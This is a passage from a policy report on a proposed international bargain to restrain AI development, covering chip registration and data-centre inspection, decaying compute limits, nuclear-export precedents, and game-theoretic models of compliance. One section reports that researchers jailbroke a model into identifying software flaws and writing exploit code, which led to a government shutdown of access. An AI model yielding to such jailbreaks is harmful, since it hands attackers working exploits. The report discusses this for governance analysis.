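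Scher and colleagues chose the thresholds to work together. On their assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would take impractically long to complete a banned training run. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend.

The limit on further training is weaker. At the same speed, the same 16 unregistered chips would reach 10^23 operations in 73 days, so someone could download an existing open-weight model and break the limit without owning enough chips to have to declare them.

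Large sites create the opposite problem, because their operators could break the rules very quickly. The same assumptions imply that 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and 100,000 could do so in under three hours. Inspectors who visited once a month, as they might for plutonium, would arrive far too late. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring at declared sites.

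New chips would be registered at the factory, and inspectors would track them until they were installed. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling the machines that make chips would need approval from the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines because chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a country long after it left the agreement. The council could also limit how many chips the world made each year.

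### What inspectors can learn from a chip

Scher and colleagues propose several ways for inspectors to check a declared data centre. Staff and tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips, and instruments would record electricity use, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what each group of chips was doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared tasks to see whether they got the same results. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

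This degree of intrusion has precedents. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each monitor the gates of designated former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country.

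One technical method is to connect chips with slow cables, so that operators can use them to serve customers but not to train a large model efficiently. This is possible because, with the methods of 2025, training a model needed chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one did.

The least burdensome arrangement for everyone would be a chip that securely reported its own activity, so that inspectors would not need to visit. Scher and colleagues think that current chips are not secure enough for this, because their owners could probably get around the controls, for example by refusing to install new software. They rely on estimates by Aarne and colleagues (2024), who expected the best solutions to take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible in months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since those estimates and still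 expected two to five more years of work. Manufacturers would then need time to build new chips or adapt old ones, so an agreement that began sooner would need inspectors on site.

Governments might find inspections of data centres hard to accept, because inspectors would be close to trade secrets, personal records and sometimes military work. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, although Scher and colleagues concede that other members might see this as unfair. Military and intelligence data centres are also the most plausible places for a government to hide a forbidden project.

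### Chips that never reach the register

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which they call excludable because suppliers can withhold them. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They accept that computing power is the closest equivalent, but expect control over it to fail.

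As part of their evidence, they cite reports that smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale despite tight export controls. They give no figures, but a hidden project would not need very many chips. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost roughly $31 million. On MIRI's assumptions, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a site of this size.

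Smuggled chips are especially hard to register because their owners already have a reason to hide them. A global agreement might bring some of them into the open. If China joined and other governments offered an amnesty, Chinese companies could declare chips they had bought illegally and keep using them. If the agreement included only the United States and its allies, as O'Keefe's might at first, those companies would still have reason to hide their chips.

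Scher and colleagues reject the argument that old chips will soon be too small a share of the world's total to matter, because a secret project needs a certain number of unregistered chips no matter how many registered ones exist. They also think voluntary declarations would not be enough, since Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

Horowitz and Kahn also expect the present concentration of suppliers to be temporary. Export controls give countries that cannot buy chips a strong reason to make their own, and Chinese companies may in time reproduce the technology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already has a domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips. This is less damaging to their proposal than to a Western export cartel, because China would help lead their coalition and its factories would come under the same monitoring. If a bargain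 left China out, inspectors would have no way to count the chips made there.

The contrast with nuclear technology is less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Natural uranium is fairly widespread, and India, Pakistan and North Korea all learned to make bomb material despite the suppliers' efforts. Suppliers could withhold the hard-to-build equipment for enrichment and reprocessing, which slowed the spread of bomb-making for a time. Chip factories are at least as hard to build. Horowitz and Kahn's argument about efficiency is more troubling, because a country that learns to enrich uranium still needs about the same amount for each bomb, while an AI developer can learn to make the same model with fewer chips.

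### From training models to running them

The MIRI draft concentrates on training because, until recently, developers improved models mainly by training larger ones. Since OpenAI released its o-series in 2024, they have also improved answers by letting a trained model do more computation on each question. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that their approach may become less effective. If two countries trained identical models within the limit, the one with more chips to run them would get better results.

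The change also makes inspection harder. Developers train these reasoning models partly by having them produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, so some of the training looks like ordinary use. Slow cables would therefore be a less reliable way to prevent such training.

Inspectors would find it much harder to verify that an existing model was doing nothing dangerous than that nobody was training a new one. They would need to know what people were asking the existing model to do. AI companies already check some requests, for instance to find users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough those checks are or whether they would remain reliable as models improved.

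In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running, but they recognised that this could change. Once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, a data centre running thousands of copies of it becomes a research laboratory, and a cap on training no longer controls what it produces. In Epoch AI tests published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt, on its own, software that would have taken engineers weeks. This falls some way short of independent research, but it makes the August 2025 judgement harder to rely on.

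### A threshold that decays

A cap on computing power loosens as training becomes more efficient, and researchers have estimated how quickly. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose estimate Scher and colleagues use, found that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability had fallen about three-fold each year. If g is the yearly improvement, then

operations needed after t years = operations needed today / g^t

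At three-fold improvement a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At six-fold improvement, it would need about 2.8 × 10^24. Chips matter more to an inspector than operations do, so the table also shows how many H100s could finish the run in 100 days, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Years from now | Operations at 3-fold a year | H100s needed for 100 days | Operations at 6-fold a year | H100s needed for 100 days |
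|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,700 | 10^26 | 11,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 140 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 16 | 2.1 × 10^21 | Less than 1 |

At the start, the developer needs a site that intelligence agencies can probably find. After two years of three-fold annual improvement, the site is small enough that they might miss it. After six years, the run fits on the 16 chips that anyone could own without declaring them. With six-fold annual improvement, it fits on those chips within four years. The calculation is rough, since it assumes that the chips always run at the same efficiency and have enough memory for the model, but a hidden project could also use fewer chips by running for longer than 100 days.

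The three-fold figure is an average over past years, and future progress could be faster or slower. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could anticipate steady improvement and adjust, but a jump might give them little warning. Some other way of building AI might also need far less computing power from the start. Progress could also slow, since the historical rate comes from a period when researchers could work and publish freely, and governments could try to restrict them.

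The amount of plutonium needed for a weapon shows no such trend. The IAEA and the US Department of Energy differ by a factor of two on how much plutonium should concern inspectors, and skilled designers need less than others. But they cannot reduce the amount nine-fold every two years, because the properties of the plutonium nucleus set a minimum. The IAEA has therefore been able to use the same significant quantities since its first safeguards glossary in 1980.

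Assuming three-fold progress each year, inspectors would have to lower the 10^24 cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four to keep it as strict as it was on the first day. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to fewer than two chips after two years, and then to a fraction of one. Scher and colleagues recognise that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous under this trend. They doubt anyone could monitor those machines and think it would be wrong to try.

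The draft lets the inspectorate's director lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The United States and China would each have a veto. Moore describes how hard it would be for the IAEA to halve a single number once, which gives little reason to expect the two countries to agree on a three-fold cut every year.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. To slow the decay, their draft would limit work on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips. If training efficiency improves three-fold a year, a capability that now needs 10^26 operations will fit under the 10^24 cap in a little over four years. If the restrictions cut progress to 1.3-fold a year, it would take more than 17. The chip register works for a long time only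 if the limits on research work too, and inspectors have much less evidence to work with when policing research.

### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors could probably detect a new training run that needed 10,000 chips or more, whether or not the operator had declared the site. At declared sites they could also check smaller runs, provided the government let them stay permanently and the operator could not fake the records. These checks would cover the most conspicuous way of building an unverified general agent today. The IAEA does a similar kind of checking on declared nuclear material, where measurement error leaves room for doubt and cameras fill some of the gaps.

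Inspectors could not reliably detect runs on a few hundred unregistered chips, and as training became more efficient, more of the runs that matter would be that small. They could not track copied weights either. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using those models. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so it creates no gap in the accounts, and the equation that inspectors use for plutonium has no counterpart for weights.

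Research ideas are harder still to monitor, although inspectors would have some leads. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance general AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and protect those who report violations. A monitored training run that used an unfamiliar technique would also be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. The IAEA's Additional Protocol similarly requires states to report some nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. But nuclear researchers need uranium or plutonium to make a weapon, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the work, whereas an AI researcher with a sufficiently efficient method might need only a few chips.

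In 1963, governments agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they left underground tests out of the treaty because those were difficult to detect. An AI agreement on the same principle would ban large training runs and allow smaller ones, at least until chips could report securely on themselves. At the historical rate of progress, though, the smaller runs could reproduce the results of today's largest ones within about six years.

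## Whether the benefits can be withheld from those who refuse

The bargain gives a state a reason to promise restraint only if refusing means going without verified AI. Premise 3 is that suppliers can withhold it from states that refuse.

### How nuclear exporters stopped undercutting one another

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian research reactor, using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters had no common conditions of sale at the time, so a government that insisted on strict terms could lose the contract to one that did not. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing plants, and France was planning to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

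Exporters began meeting in London to end this competition, and the meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. Their 1978 guidelines supplemented the trigger list with a promise to be cautious about selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to anyone. France dropped its sales to South Korea and Pakistan, largely under American pressure, while West Germany kept its contract with Brazil.

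At first these rules put states outside the NPT at only a slight disadvantage. A state could buy a reactor, accept inspections of that reactor alone, and make plutonium in another that it had built itself. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the group's members agreed to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. India refused and lost access to most foreign fuel and reactors. By the middle of the 2000s its mines could not produce enough uranium, and its reactors ran well below capacity.

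### The exemption for India

In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen nuclear trade between their countries. The plan required the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive its 1992 rule, which it did in September 2008 after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for stricter terms. India promised to put its civilian reactors under safeguards, to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, and not to pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. India decided which reactors were civilian, naming 14 of 22, and kept its weapons and the plants that make material for them.

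The exemption weakened the incentive to join the treaty. Members without nuclear weapons had agreed not to acquire them and had opened all their nuclear material to inspection. India now had similar access to foreign fuel and reactors without doing either. Critics also argued that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Pakistan asked for the same terms and the United States refused. China then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that its contract predated its membership of the group.

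Defenders of the exemption could reply that 34 years of denial had not made India disarm, and that the deal brought inspectors into reactors they had never been allowed to see. No member has since left the treaty to copy India, but few governments could expect the same treatment, because Washington made the exception for a large economy it wanted as a partner.

Suppliers' commercial motive to exempt countries that refuse the bargain would be stronger in AI than in nuclear trade. AI suppliers want large countries as customers, and several of those countries could plausibly refuse. If a large country can expect an exemption after a few years outside the bargain, it has a reason to wait rather than join.

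### What a refusing state could download

A nuclear exporter that broke with the other suppliers in the 1970s helped one customer over the years it took to build a plant, whereas a company that publishes an AI model's weights supplies every country on the same day and cannot take them back. An AI version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would therefore have to include every developer with a good model, because a single one outside the group could supply what the others withhold.

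How much a refusing state would lose depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which their developers keep on their own computers. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6. The margins of error for the two April models' scores overlap, so any estimate of the lag in months is approximate.

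Newer estimates of the lag for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models trail by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and by about 7 months on a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. These results do not show that the overall gap has widened, because they come from different tests. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers could not have prepared for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

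A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, to calculate that the open model GLM-5.2 had caught up with a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, compared with 60 for the best closed model.

A simple formula shows what such a lag would be worth to a state that refused the bargain and relied on open models. Let g be the factor by which the value of the best AI grows each year, and L the lag in months. Then

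share of the frontier's value still available = 1 / g^(L/12)

| Yearly growth in the value of the best AI | Share available with a 4-month lag | Share available with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 79 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 10-fold | 46 per cent | 26 per cent |

The growth rates are invented, and the formula assumes the state has enough chips to run the models, but the result is still a problem for the bargain. Dalrymple hoped that verified AI would provide 17 to 20 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. A state that refused the bargain and downloaded general models would get more than that in all four cases, at least until something went wrong. Members could narrow the gap if the agreement let them keep today's general models, as the MIRI draft does.

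These models are already good enough for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic rich. Dangerous abilities spread with the useful ones. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

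### What it would still lack

A state that refused the bargain might be able to download a model, but it would still need chips to run it. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 400 gigabytes of fast memory, and an H100 chip has 80. About six chips could therefore run one copy, including some working space, which would be enough for a laboratory or a ministry. Using the same model across a country's hospitals, schools and companies would take thousands of chips, and very few firms make them. Smugglers get some chips past export controls, but a national health service could hardly rely on that supply.

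Suppliers could deny a country the wide use of AI far more easily than they could stop it from training one capable model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of Kimi K2.6. It gives Kimi K2.5 nearly the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5, which it thinks needed about eleven times as many operations. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could finish a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about ten weeks. This is a lower limit on what the country would need, because it would also need researchers, data and many smaller experiments.

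Companies may also stop releasing open models. In Epoch's data, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen model in July 2025 but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus, released in spring 2026, only as a service on its own computers. If the leading Chinese companies all did the same, a state that refused the bargain would be left with increasingly outdated models.

Verified AI is harder to pirate than a general model in one respect. A certificate for a grid controller applies to a mathematical model of a particular grid, so another country that copied the controller would have to describe its own grid, retrain the network and search for a new proof, and would probably want help from the supplier's engineers. Verified software is easier to copy because an operating system behaves the same in any country that installs it. Withholding it would also make the supplier's own members less safe, since the safety of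 a shared network depends partly on everybody using such software.

A supplier can withhold chips, services and expert help much more easily than files. Selling AI as a service would make its benefits as easy to withhold as reactor fuel, and the American government showed in June 2026 that it could quickly shut off such a service.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from both models. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad,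 and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. That day, AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the controls were the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

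The government acted after hearing of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed nothing special, because weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws in the company's tests. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders compare the two cases. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreign customers a useful service, while an attacker could have found the reported ability elsewhere.

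The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Gold (2026) reported in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners.

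The order shows that control over access to a hosted model gives real leverage. A country that loses its fuel supplier can run a reactor for many months on the fuel already inside, while Anthropic's customers lost their newest models in an evening. But the cutoff was crude, and a treaty would need to cut off one state while still serving its neighbours. That requires knowing who is ultimately making each request, including requests that pass through other companies' software.

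The episode is much weaker evidence that a cut-off would persuade a government to accept restraint, because Washington placed conditions on the supplier, Anthropic, and asked nothing of foreign states. In a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity.

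### What the buyers concluded

European governments took the shutdown as a warning about depending on American suppliers. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and called the shutdown another reason for Europe to strengthen its "technological sovereignty", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that European leaders had united in calling for Europe to develop its own frontier models.

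The researchers quoted by The Decoder shared the alarm but disagreed on the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a large joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and proposed securing access through contracts linked to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade policy threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against relying on companies to keep publishing open-weight models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen thought Europe also lacked the basic conditions for a frontier model, including large data centres and enough power stations.

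Companies reacted less strongly. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most still put performance ahead of independence, and cited the EU's own estimate that the bloc depends on outsiders for over 80 per cent of key digital products, services and infrastructure. For now, Europe keeps buying from foreign suppliers despite its complaints. This helps a supplier that hopes to use access as leverage, provided it does not do so too often.

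Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, considers the fears overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to the jailbreak by an administration that had only export controls available, and thinks Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies. He is probably right about the motive, but buyers have to plan for what a supplier can do, and they now know Washington can cut off their access. Reiners himself recommends that the United States guarantee its allies access, and worries they will otherwise turn to cheap Chinese open-weight models.

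Nuclear suppliers have caused the same reaction. In the 1970s Iran under the Shah bought a share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, which entitled it to a tenth of the output. The arrangement collapsed after the 1979 revolution, and France never delivered the fuel. Iranian officials have since used the case to argue that their country must enrich uranium itself. They may have other motives, as most Western governments believe, but the broken contract gave them an argument that is hard to answer. An AI supplier that cut off its customers for reasons unconnected with the treaty could push them to train their own models.

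The IAEA partly protects states against political cutoffs of nuclear fuel. It owns a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and a state that complies with IAEA safeguards can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons. An international body could similarly host verified AI in several countries, so that no single government could turn it off. But the hosts would then hold the weights and could keep them after breaking the agreement, whereas the IAEA can cut off access to its reserve by refusing to sell. Protecting access from political interference would therefore make it harder to withdraw the benefits from a state that broke the deal.

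### Offers already made on other terms

Governments already offer one another access to AI, and a state weighing the bargain would compare it with those offers.

The United States came closest to a system of conditional access in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration's Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule. The rule let eighteen allies import advanced chips almost freely, set national limits for most other countries, and barred imports by states under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. A government could double its limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight models.

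The limits would have slowed most countries' progress in AI, and in that sense the rule would have restrained them. But it would have rationed chips without requiring any promise about what their owners built, and it placed no limit on the United States. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Reiners notes that later the same year the administration also relaxed controls on Nvidia chips for China, reasoning that refusing to sell would only hand the market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Before nuclear exporters had common rules, they were also tempted to sell so as not to lose the market to rivals.

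In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven governments signed its founding declaration, and *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai 2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The American government said the group's purpose was to reduce "coercive dependencies", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, and denied that it wanted to isolate anyone. The Carnegie Endowment reported in March 2026 that some observers in India nevertheless saw a club whose members could block semiconductor supplies to others.

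Members of Pax Silica receive less than the word "club" suggests. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but lists the criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The European Union joined in late June 2026, within weeks of the Fable 5 order. Reiners writes that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior official for digital policy, asked above all for a guarantee of access to American chips and models, and left the summit without one. The National (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, defended a "very careful, deliberate approach to managing the release of our most advanced models" at the same summit.

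Washington is asking its partners to favour AI growth over restraint. At the June summit, thirty-five countries signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in which they express a desire for an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. The text is published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. At a summit in India in February, the American delegation combined its offer of AI exports with "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

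One proposal within Pax Silica would suit an agreement on restraint. *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates, a large buyer of American chips, suggested a system that would let members verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Buyers apparently will accept some monitoring in return for reliable supply, but they have not had to say whether they would also accept limits on what they build.

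Countries can use China's main offer, open-weight models, without signing an agreement. Epoch lists Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from Chinese developers, as open-weight models without restrictions on use. China's government promotes such releases as a benefit to developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and share the technology more widely. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Li spoke of balancing development with security, but he did not propose that members give up any kind of AI.

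| Offer | What other states receive | What they give in return | Restraint on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule (January to May 2025) | Advanced chips, up to a limit for most countries | Security standards and, for a higher limit, export controls aligned with Washington's | No promise asked; the chip limits would have slowed some countries |
| Pax Silica declaration (December 2025) | Investment and cooperation on the AI supply chain | Cooperation on minerals, energy and chips | None |
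| AI Opportunity statement (June 2026) | Wider access to AI | Support for pro-growth policies | None; favours faster development |
| Chinese open-weight models | Weights to download, copy and modify | At most, compliance with a licence | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed July 2025) | Shared technology and a part in setting rules | Membership, on terms that the proposal left open | None |

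Both governments therefore compete for partners, and neither asks them for restraint. A supplier that now demanded it would be offering worse terms than its rival, as a strict nuclear exporter was in 1974. The nuclear exporters solved this problem because the Soviet Union joined the United States, France and West Germany in the London meetings from 1975, so a customer refused by one side could not simply go to the other. An equivalent group for AI would need China in it from the start, and Beijing would have to persuade or compel its companies to stop publishing their best general models. Those releases win Chinese companies foreign users and weaken American leverage, so Beijing would want something substantial in return.

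## Whether both sides would keep their promises

Suppose that China joined a suppliers' group and its members agreed to withhold verified AI from any state that refused restraint. Each government in the deal would still have to decide, year after year, whether to keep its side. A supplier could stop sharing once its rivals had fallen too far behind to matter, and a recipient could accept the verified systems and still build general agents. No court could compel either side, so the deal would last only if both gained more by keeping it than by breaking it (premise 4).

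### A deal enforced by the threat to race

Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model of this kind of deal. This report uses their July 2022 draft, released by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The Centre still lists the paper under the same abstract, and no later version seems to have appeared.

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge that grows in whole units. The gap, G, is the number of units by which the leader is ahead. In every period each state decides whether to do research, under these rules:

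- Research costs 1 per period and produces a new unit of knowledge with probability ν.
- Each unit that pushes the frontier forward has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that permanently changes the balance between the two. The first state to reach it gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.
- Research sometimes causes a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals can easily misuse. A failure costs both states λ, whoever caused it, and a state doing research causes one with probability φ.
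- Every unit of knowledge is worth α per period. If both states have the unit they split this value, and if only the leader has it the leader keeps it all.
- At the end of a period the leader can hand over some of its extra knowledge. Because the leader has already tested it, the laggard can use it without risking a failure.

Both states care less about the future than the present, by a factor δ per period.

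Without an agreement, the states race, although in some cases a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up. Under the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older unit each time it makes a discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader ever fails to share or the laggard does research, both go back to racing permanently, a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger.

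The leader gains certainty that it will reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

Stafford and Trager work through an example with δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, an expected failure cost λφ of 0.25 per period for each state doing research, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. All values are multiples of the cost of one period of research.

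A gain of 1 in every later period is worth 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19 today, so winning the race is worth 19 and losing it is worth −76. A leader working alone has a 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 chance of reaching transformative AI in any period, so getting there takes 25 periods on average.

In this example, even a hopeless laggard would do research if it had no deal. One discovery would bring it half of 0.9 in every later period, which is worth 8.55. A period of research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, so it brings in 3.42 on average. That is more than the combined 1.25 the laggard expects to lose, made up of 1 for the research and 0.25 from its own failures.

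The leader is tempted to break its promise just after a discovery. If it shares an older unit, it gives up half the value of that unit, which is also 8.55. If it refuses, it keeps this amount but starts a race, which brings extra failures and some risk of losing the prize. Solving the game for each gap gives the values below, and the outcomes match those Stafford and Trager report. The laggard's payoffs exclude the value of the knowledge it already has.

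| Gap | What the leader saves by not sharing | What the resulting race costs the leader | Laggard's payoff from the deal | Laggard's payoff from racing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.55 | 11.66 | −2.41 | 1.65 | Laggard breaks the deal |
| 2 | 8.55 | 9.35 | −2.41 | −4.65 | Both keep it |
| 3 | 8.55 | 8.05 | −2.41 | −8.19 | Leader breaks the deal |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to try. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would rather keep its discoveries. Both want the deal only at a gap of 2, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

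When the penalty for losing the race is cut from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, because it has less to lose by letting the leader win. But the leader also has less to fear from a race. Even at a gap of 1, it loses only 7.38 by racing, less than the 8.55 it saves by not sharing, so it breaks the deal at every gap. In this model, high stakes help cooperation because they make the leader afraid enough to share.

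Stafford and Trager find that if ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough, no gap will support a deal. In their example, raising α from 0.9 to 1.1 is enough to rule one out. The leader then loses 10.45 by sharing a unit but only about 10 by racing at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard still prefers to race. This weakens the prospects for a bargain over a general-purpose technology, where each advance is worth a lot in ordinary business.

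The model can't be used to judge whether the United States and China are at the right distance. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of some months into units of knowledge, and Stafford and Trager chose their numbers to illustrate the effect, not to match any real country. The model also has only two players, whereas a real leader might be at the right distance from one rival and too close to another. Babic and Wong (2026), who argue for cooperation between Washington and Beijing, point out that Saudi Arabia wants to become the third-largest AI market and that companies in France and Israel aim to lead in specialised uses.

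### When the states cannot see each other's research

The basic model assumes that each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions. In each, one side has no way to check on the other.

In the first extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge. It cannot openly use its own discoveries without revealing the research, and if it causes a failure, the leader realises what has happened and ends the deal. For some parameter values the laggard gains from secret research, so the leader expects it and refuses to share. For others the laggard does better by staying honest, for instance when transformative AI is probably many periods away, or when failures are likely or very harmful. Some laggards would stay honest even if they could never be caught, because they get the leader's knowledge for free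 and would have to spend resources on their own research.

The other extension lets the leader hide its discoveries. The laggard no longer knows when it is owed something, so the leader instead promises one unit of knowledge every K periods. This deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that makes no discoveries for a long time runs out of extra knowledge to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. The deal can still work if discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and no single one is likely to be decisive.

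Stafford and Trager suggest that a little cheating could help, since a laggard that expects to get away with small violations may agree to a deal it would otherwise reject. They think large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that the leader would probably notice. These results make chip inspection less of a problem, because an agreement can survive without perfect inspection. But the extensions work best when the decisive breakthrough is a long way off, and a government that expects it within a few years has much more to gain from a secret project.

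### Why access to AI works like a payment

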